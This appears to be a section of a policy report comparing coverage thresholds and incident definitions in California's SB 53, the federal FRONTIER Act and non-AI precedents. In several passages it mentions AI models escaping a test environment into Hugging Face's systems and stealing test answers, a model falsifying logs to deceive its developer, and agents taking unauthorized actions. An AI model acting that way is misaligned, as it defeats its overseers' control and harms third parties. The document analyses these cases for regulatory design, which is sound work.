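The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit six common air pollutants. In 1977, Congress told the agency to review each limit by the end of 1980 and every five years after that, and to revise it where necessary.

In 1971, the EPA issued the original limits on schedule, within 120 days of the law's enactment. But it met the first review deadline for only one of the six pollutants and finished two other reviews four years late, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986). GAO attributed the delays to lengthy reviews inside and outside the agency, managers waiting for new research, and turnover among senior officials. For one pollutant, the EPA extended the public comment period by 11 months.

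Citizens can sue the EPA when it misses a deadline for reviewing a pollution limit, and courts can order it to finish the review. The agency reviewed its carbon monoxide limit in 1994 and missed the next deadline. After a federal court ruled against it, the agency completed the review in 2011 and kept the limit unchanged, as the law allows.

The threat of a lawsuit works only if someone wants the review. According to Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), reviews for carbon monoxide, lead, nitrogen oxides, sulfur dioxide and ozone were all overdue in April 2026, but nobody was suing to force them. Environmental groups often bring these cases, but the law firm says they did not want the current administration to do the reviews because they expected to dislike the results.

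Finishing a review on time does not settle the limit either. In 2018, the EPA announced plans to speed up reviews while disbanding an expert panel that had helped with them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020). It completed its ozone review in 2020, five years after the last revision, and kept the limit. It also kept the limit on fine particles that year, then lowered it from 12.0 to 9.0 micrograms per cubic meter in 2024 under a new administration (Jones (2026), in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*). After another change of administration, the EPA asked a court to strike down the new limit. The court unanimously refused in June 2026 (Daly (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*).

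The EPA can change what it measures as well as the numeric limit. In 1987, it replaced its limit on all airborne particles with one on particles small enough to inhale, and in 1997 it added a separate limit for the finest ones.

### The size at which banks face stricter rules

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Congress did not schedule a review of this threshold or link it to economic growth. Critics argued that it covered ordinary regional banks, and even Barney Frank, one of the act's two main sponsors, came to think it was too low.

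In May 2018, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which of the stricter rules should apply to banks with at least $100 billion in assets. The US economy had grown by a little over a third since 2010, before adjusting for inflation, so a threshold that had grown at the same rate would have been just under $70 billion.

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, well above the old threshold but below the new one. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, concluded in an official review that looser rules adopted after the 2018 law, along with less assertive supervision, had contributed to the failure. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have had to hold more assets it could sell quickly.

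The threshold was probably only part of the cause. Supervisors had found serious weaknesses at the bank but did not make it fix them in time, and the 2018 law still allowed the Federal Reserve to apply stricter rules to a bank of that size. Customers also withdrew more than $40 billion in a single day, which might have overwhelmed the bank even under the old rules.

The case also shows that a delay built into a threshold can matter when a company grows quickly. The bank's assets roughly tripled from the end of 2019 to the end of 2021. The rules gave growing banks time to adjust, so its first official stress test (a check on whether it could survive a severe recession) was not due until 2024, three years after its assets passed $100 billion. SB 53's revenue test has a similar but shorter delay.

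### Merger notifications

Companies must notify federal antitrust agencies before completing a large merger. Congress set the main threshold at $15 million in 1976 and left it there until 2001, when it rose to $50 million. The agencies received 4,926 notifications in fiscal year 2000 and 1,187 in 2002, although the end of a merger boom explains part of the drop.

Congress also required yearly adjustments from 2005, based on gross national product (GNP), the total income earned by a country's residents and businesses. The Federal Trade Commission uses this formula:

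new threshold = $50 million × latest fiscal year's GNP ÷ fiscal year 2003's GNP

The threshold rose from $53.1 million in 2005 to $126.4 million in 2025, although it fell from $65.2 million to $63.4 million in 2010, after the recession. The commission does not have to decide whether a change is wise, so lobbying or a lack of staff is unlikely to delay a change.

But adjusting the threshold for economic growth cannot correct a poor measure. A dominant company can still buy a promising young rival for less than the threshold. The adjustment also depends on official GNP figures that few people dispute, and governments publish no comparable figures for training compute or algorithmic efficiency.

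### How California's review compares

| Threshold | Who can change it | Deadline and consequences | Automatic? | Can the measure change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer exports | The executive branch, after reporting to Congress | International list revised yearly; no penalty for delay | No | Yes, as in 2006 |
| Air quality | EPA | Every five years; citizens can sue | No | Yes |
| Bank size | Congress | None | No | Only Congress can replace the main test |
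| Merger notifications | Congress sets the formula and the Federal Trade Commission applies it | Yearly | Yes | No, only the number |
| California's AI review | The Legislature | Yearly report; no deadline for a decision | No | The department can recommend a new measure, but only the Legislature can adopt it |

California's arrangement is most like the one for banks, because the legislature must act before a threshold changes. Congress left the bank threshold alone for eight years, then raised it fivefold. California lawmakers will receive a report with a recommendation every year, which should make such long neglect less likely. The report is also due before any decision, whereas presidents wrote their reports on computer exports to justify increases they had already chosen.

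Experience with air quality and export rules gives reasons to expect less from periodic review. The EPA has often missed its review deadlines even though citizens can sue it, and presidents kept raising the export limit after the GAO had found their reports inadequate.

These four cases cannot show how often periodic review succeeds, because they are well-documented examples rather than a random sample, and thresholds that cause little trouble attract less attention from auditors and courts. They also differ from AI in what regulators had to track. Air-quality limits, for example, mainly follow scientific evidence about harm, and new evidence does not make a limit obsolete at a predictable rate.

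From 2005 to 2025, the merger threshold grew by about 4.4% a year. The export limit doubled roughly every year from 1992 to 2002, while frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. A 19-month delay, as in California's first review, would leave the merger threshold about 7% out of date, the export limit off by a factor of 3, and a threshold meant to follow the largest AI training runs off by a factor of about 13. The export limit rose more slowly than training compute, but presidents still needed the power to change it without a new law to keep it current. They used that power seven times from 1993 to early 2002.

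A threshold that is too low does less damage in an AI transparency law than in export control. Exporters needed the government's permission to sell a computer above the limit, although officials approved 15 of the 16 applications in 2001 for computers of at least 85,000 MTOPS. A developer above California's thresholds has to file reports but can release its model without approval. California can therefore set a low threshold and leave it unchanged between reviews with less risk than export officials could.

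## Other ways to decide who is covered and what is reported

The simplest change is to lower the compute threshold. Moving it from 10^26 operations to the EU's 10^25 would cover dozens more models, but not an open-weight model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations. Legislators could also let the threshold change over time, measure something other than compute, or give an official the power to add developers.

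Four cases, most of them from earlier examples, show what each change would do:

- A laboratory with $2 billion from investors and $10 million a year in revenue trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations.
- A developer that has never trained anything larger releases a highly capable open-weight model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations.
- AI agents running on a frontier model attack forty companies over a year, at a cost of $100 million each time.
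- OpenAI's models break out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, as they did in July 2026.

### Thresholds that move by formula or by rank

A formula could change the compute threshold every January without a vote, much as indexing does for US merger notifications. None of the three state laws includes such a formula. To keep covering the same level of ability, the threshold would have to fall as algorithms improved. A formula based on Tadepalli's central rate would divide it by 2.5 each year, from 10^26 operations in 2026 to 2.6 × 10^24 in 2030. The law would then cover a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations in 2030 or later. Each model should keep the threshold of the year in which it was trained, because an old model does not become more capable when newer ones become more efficient.

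A formula that followed the largest training runs would raise the threshold instead. At fivefold growth a year, the threshold would reach 5 × 10^26 in January 2027. That is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run, so no known model exceeds it. The formula would keep raising the threshold even if growth slowed.

Unlike the merger formula, a compute formula could not rely on official figures. Much of the evidence would come from the companies the law regulates, and a developer that kept its efficiency gains secret would help keep the threshold high.

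A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far avoids the need to forecast. For example, the law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, which is 5 × 10^25 operations if the largest run is Grok 4's. SB 53's yearly review has a similar goal, to cover models at the frontier, but the act does not turn that goal into a rule.

The drawback is that a developer's duties would depend on its rivals' confidential compute figures, so a government agency would have to collect those figures from many companies and tell each one whether the law covered it. A single enormous run could also exempt every other developer. If one company used 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and Grok 3, at 3.5 × 10^26, would no longer be covered even though it would be no safer than before. A developer that expected this could delay its own release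 until the rival had finished. Covering "the five largest developers" would keep the number of companies steady, but the sixth would be exempt however dangerous its models were.

### Testing what models can do

The law could name a set of tests and cover any developer whose model scored above a certain level, whatever its compute or revenue. Heim and Koessler had a similar approach in mind when they recommended using compute only as a first filter. Testing is the most direct way to cover developers of efficient open-weight models, and it would also cover laboratories with few sales.

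A threshold based on test scores is harder to apply than one based on compute. Epoch AI's index gives Grok 4 a score of 147.4, with an interval of 144.6 to 150.0, so if the threshold were 148, nobody could be sure whether the law covered the model. Developers would learn their duties only after training. Small companies would have to pay for tests to prove they were exempt, unless the law also set a compute floor below which nobody had to test. Officials would have to replace the tests as models improved, probably more often than they would have to revise a compute threshold.

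Developers could also game the tests by training a model to do badly on a published test, or by testing it without the tools that customers will later connect to it. Government testers could prevent some of this, but only for models they knew about and could use.

### Counting what a company spends

In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a Carnegie Endowment paper that lawmakers should regulate companies instead of models. Coverage would depend on a feature of the company, such as its spending on AI research and development. They reasoned that much of the risk comes from what a company does as a whole, including its security, research and in-house use of AI, and that no single model's training compute measures this.

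A bill introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan uses spending, but only alongside other tests. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model by the same 10^26 operations as the state laws. It then sorts frontier developers, together with their affiliates, by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

| Tier | Gross revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years |
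|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A developer must meet both tests to enter a higher tier, and each tier keeps the duties of the one below and adds more, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The requirements for a framework and a yearly audit begin at the large tier.

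The laboratory with little revenue would still fall below the large tier, even if it spent all $2 billion of its funding on AI, because it takes in only $30 million over three years. But this revenue test is much easier to meet than the states' test. It requires an average of $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of the $500 million that the states require in a single year.

The bill handles some other cases better than the state laws do. The supermarket chain that spent $1,400 on fine-tuning would not need a framework, because its AI spending would fall short of the bill's $1 billion threshold, whatever its grocery sales. A fast-growing company's duties could begin before the next January, because the bill applies the tests on the first day of every month.

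A spending test without the revenue condition would still exempt the supermarket from the full duties, but would impose them on the laboratory once it had spent $1 billion.

A spending test's main weakness is that it favors efficient developers. A company that earns $600 million a year and trains a frontier model for $90 million is subject to the full duties in all three states but might never spend $1 billion in three years. Under the July bill, a company that spent $2 billion on models that each used less than 10^26 operations would not be a frontier developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach could cover that company, because coverage does not have to depend on a single large model.

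Companies could also use accounting to stay below a spending threshold. The bill counts spending whether a company records it as a yearly expense or a long-term investment, which prevents the most obvious trick. But developers use the same chips to train models and to serve customers, so a developer near the threshold could attribute more of the chips' cost to serving customers. It could also get cheap computing from a partner that does not control it, which would lower its recorded spending without reducing its training.

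### Combining tests or designating developers

Joining tests with "or" instead of "and" makes them harder to avoid, because a developer has to stay below every threshold rather than one. A law could cover any model that used more than 10^26 operations or scored highly on a capability test. It could impose the full duties on any covered developer with at least $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in AI spending. The first rule would cover the efficient open-weight model, and the second would apply to the laboratory.

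The drawback is that the errors add up. If each of three tests wrongly covers 5 out of every 100 developers that pose little risk, together they could cover as many as 15. If the original developer's compute counted, the supermarket would be one of them, because its revenue alone would be enough.

An official could instead decide case by case which models to cover, as the European Commission can by designating models below 10^25 operations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington research institute's comparison of state and international rules, lists this power among the main differences between the EU's approach and the American bills. Such a power would let a government cover a dangerous model as soon as it had evidence, without first finding a threshold that fits every developer.

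That evidence is easiest to get for open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. It is much harder to get for a model that a small developer keeps in-house, because the government may not know the model exists. Requiring a short notice for every training run above, say, 10^24 operations would help, although it would add another fixed threshold.

Designation also gives companies a reason to lobby and officials an opportunity to play favorites. A governor's appointee could designate a critic's company but not a donor's. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would make favoritism harder but slow the process.

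### OpenAI's request to California

On August 21, 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web, OpenAI wanted developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, and wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Hugging Face's chief executive had called on August 3 for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

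OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and also "compromise the third party's confidential information". The July event fits this definition because the models broke into another company and stole test answers.

Several similar events would not fit:

- A model shuts down a hospital's network without reading any of its data.
- A model breaks into its own developer's systems, which do not belong to a third party.
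- Hackers steal a model's weights, which is not conduct by the model.
- A model submits a false tip through a public police website, which bypasses no security controls.

An amendment would have to settle whether the word "could" extends the definition to conduct that was capable of compromising confidential information but did not. If it does, developers would have to watch for failed break-ins too. If the definition covers only completed break-ins, the first report would come after another company had already been broken into.

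The request would close a timing gap in SB 53, which defines a frontier model as one that "was" trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could argue that a model that has used only 6 × 10^25 so far is not yet a frontier model, even if the developer plans to pass 10^26. The monitoring duty would also help, because SB 53 sets no deadline for detecting an incident. But monitoring every training run costs money, and a company could satisfy a vague duty with a monitor that rarely raises an alarm.

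Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider was more cynical, pointing out that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Both can be right, and the gap exists regardless of OpenAI's motives.

The request was also a change of direction, since OpenAI had proposed in June that Congress adopt the core of the three state laws and then override the states' own rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. If Congress had copied the states' incident definition unchanged, it would have applied nationwide. California officials said that definition did not cover OpenAI's break-in a month later.

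### Reporting events that caused no harm

A near-miss rule covers certain events regardless of how much damage they did. The July FRONTIER Act takes this approach for two of its four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model. The states require death or bodily injury for both. The Act keeps the states' categories for deception, which does not require harm, and for harm from a catastrophic risk.

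Under this definition, the theft of weights in the earlier hospital example would be reportable in February, when it happened. The escape that did $900 million of damage without injuring anyone would also be reportable. The Hugging Face event would probably count as a loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, interprets that category as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment, but its author is not a lawyer and the bill's definitions do not include "loss of control".

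The sponsors knew about the event. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, the announcement by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Erin Houchin mentioned an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed in August to add language on containing AI models.

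An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, also dropped the requirement of actual harm. But it left out deception, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so a developer might not have had to report that a model falsified its logs to fool the developer, unless the model also did something else on the list. The draft would also have counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue, so the laboratory without revenue would not even have had to report incidents.

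The EU has reached a similar result through guidance. The European Commission's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, although the AI Act's definition does not mention them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that the guidelines are not binding, but the Commission says it will enforce the act according to them. Issuing guidelines is faster than amending a statute, but a provider could challenge the Commission's reading in court.

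A duty to report escapes falls hardest on developers that confine their models, even if an agency has enough staff to sort near-miss reports, as in aviation. A company that tests its models in a sealed environment would have to report every breach, but one that gives its models open internet access from the start may have less to report, even though its practices are riskier, because its models have nothing to escape from. A law can avoid this by also requiring reports when a model enters anyone else's systems without authorization, however it got there.

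### Lower and cumulative harm figures

Lowering the $1 billion threshold to $50 million would make each of the forty attacks large enough to count. A $100 million threshold would still exclude them, because each attack costs exactly $100 million and the laws require more than the stated amount. CSIS found that the American frontier AI bills it compared all set the threshold for harm to people at more than 50 or 100 deaths and for damage at more than $1 billion. No state has yet tried a much lower figure.

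A cumulative threshold would add up the harm linked to a developer's models over, say, twelve months. If the attacks came once a week, the eleventh would push the total past $1 billion. The Great American AI Act draft moved toward this by leaving "single incident" out of its definition of catastrophic risk. That might allow separate losses to be added together, but a clear rule would have to state the period and which losses count.

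A cumulative threshold can be slow to trigger reporting. In the example of the in-house agents whose unauthorized actions doubled every quarter, the total cost of those actions over four consecutive quarters would first exceed $1 billion in the third quarter of the second year, when it would reach $1.2 billion. The agents would have taken 1,270 unauthorized actions by the end of that quarter. A duty to report the number of actions each quarter, with no minimum, would have revealed the doubling within the first year.

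Adding up harm is also difficult. Victims do not always know which model an attacker used, and developers do not always learn about an attack or how much harm it caused. A developer could keep the total down by giving each new version of a model a new name, so the law should count harm by developer rather than by model. It should also not treat a high total as proof of carelessness, because a company with a billion users will be linked to more harm than one with a thousand.

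Neither change would have made the Hugging Face event reportable, because its known damage was limited. A lower harm threshold helps capture events that cause substantial damage, while a near-miss rule helps capture alarming events that cause little.

### Who could change the federal definitions

The July FRONTIER Act would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. Every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an increase was justified and publish the reasons. A new threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

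This restriction conflicts with the bill's own criteria. The Under Secretary must aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, accounting for improvements in algorithms and hardware. If those improvements made models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations dangerous, the criteria would call for a lower threshold, but only Congress could set one. The Under Secretary also cannot use this power to change the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident.

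The new office would need enough staff to do this work. A lack of resources hampered the Commerce Department's work on computer export limits. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill does little to establish the office.

Congress had three frontier AI proposals before it in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act and that Obernolte was not formally a sponsor of the new version. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. The paper compares what regulators could do under each proposal, but not whom it would cover or which events developers would have to report. The definitions discussed here come from the July FRONTIER Act, and Trahan's revision may have changed them.

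The SAFE AI Act's sponsors say it would require incident reporting. Rep. Sara Jacobs called the proposal "built to adapt as the technology changes" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), but the announcement does not specify who could change the proposal's definitions. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. By then, at Tadepalli's central rate, a developer could match a model that needed 10^26 operations with about a quarter as many.

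None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so California could have a lower threshold than the federal one. But California must try to align with federal definitions in its yearly review, so a federal power to raise thresholds but not lower them would pressure the state to follow each increase.

### The alternatives compared

The table applies each change to the four cases. A dash means that the result stays the same as under the present state laws.

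| Change | Laboratory with little revenue | Open-weight model, 4 × 10^24 operations | Forty attacks of $100 million | Hugging Face event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lighter duties only | Not covered | Probably not reportable | Not reportable, according to California officials |
| Compute threshold that falls 2.5-fold a year | – | Covered if trained in 2030 or later | – | – |
| A tenth of the largest run, with no revenue test | Full duties | – | – | – |
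| Capability test, with no compute or revenue test | Full duties if its model scores high enough | Covered if it scores high enough | – | – |
| $1 billion in AI spending instead of the revenue test | Full duties once it has spent that much | – | – | – |
| Compute or capability, then revenue or spending | Full duties once it has spent $1 billion | Covered if it scores high enough | – | – |
| Official designation | Full duties if designated | Covered if designated | – | – |
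| OpenAI's request | – | – | Reportable only if they happen during training or evaluation and expose confidential data | Reportable |
| Duty to report break-ins without harm | – | – | Each break-in reportable | Reportable |
| Harm threshold of $50 million | – | – | Each attack reportable | – |
| Cumulative threshold of $1 billion a year | – | – | Reportable from the eleventh attack | – |
| July FRONTIER Act | Lowest tier only | – | Reportable if the developer lost control of the agents | Probably reportable |

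No single change handles all four cases. Coverage rules determine who must report and incident rules determine what they must report, so a law needs changes to both. Even with a perfect definition of an incident, the open-weight model's developer would not have to report one if it remained exempt.

Most of the changes replace one cutoff with another. A capability test removes the 10^26 threshold but needs a minimum score, and a spending test replaces $500 million in revenue with some amount of spending. Designation can work without a number, but the official still needs a standard, such as the EU's "high-impact capabilities". A court may have to decide what that standard means. A near-miss rule comes closest to removing the cutoff, because it drops the requirement that someone be hurt, but developers must still decide whether a model that briefly reached the internet was out of control.

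### The case for fixed numbers

A fixed number lets a developer know its duties before it spends anything on training. This matters because a large developer can be fined $1 million for breaking the rules, and it is unfair to punish a company for failing to predict a test score or an official's decision. The fine-tuning dispute shows that a fixed compute threshold still leaves some uncertainty, but lawmakers could settle that dispute by adding one sentence to the definition.

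Fixed numbers are also easy to administer. A state does not need a testing laboratory to compare a company's revenue with $500 million, and it can apply the rule the same way to every company. Verifying training compute is harder, but a regulator with access to the company's records would still find it easier than measuring how dangerous a model is.

Resistance to political pressure is a more mixed advantage of fixed thresholds. Changing California's 10^26 threshold takes a public vote, whereas an official with rulemaking power could change it after private meetings with the industry. The EPA's limit on fine particles shows how an agency's position can reverse when the administration changes. But companies can also pressure the lawmakers who set the number, as the bargaining over California's revenue threshold suggests, and the result is then hard to change.

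Another practical argument for modest, predictable rules is that lawmakers are more likely to pass them, and even an imperfect threshold produces more information once enacted than a better one that lawmakers reject. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals had failed while more moderate ones became law.

These advantages matter most for expensive duties that a company needs time to prepare for, such as the framework and the audit, and much less for incident reports, which take little effort to file. A developer that is unsure whether an escape counts can just report it.
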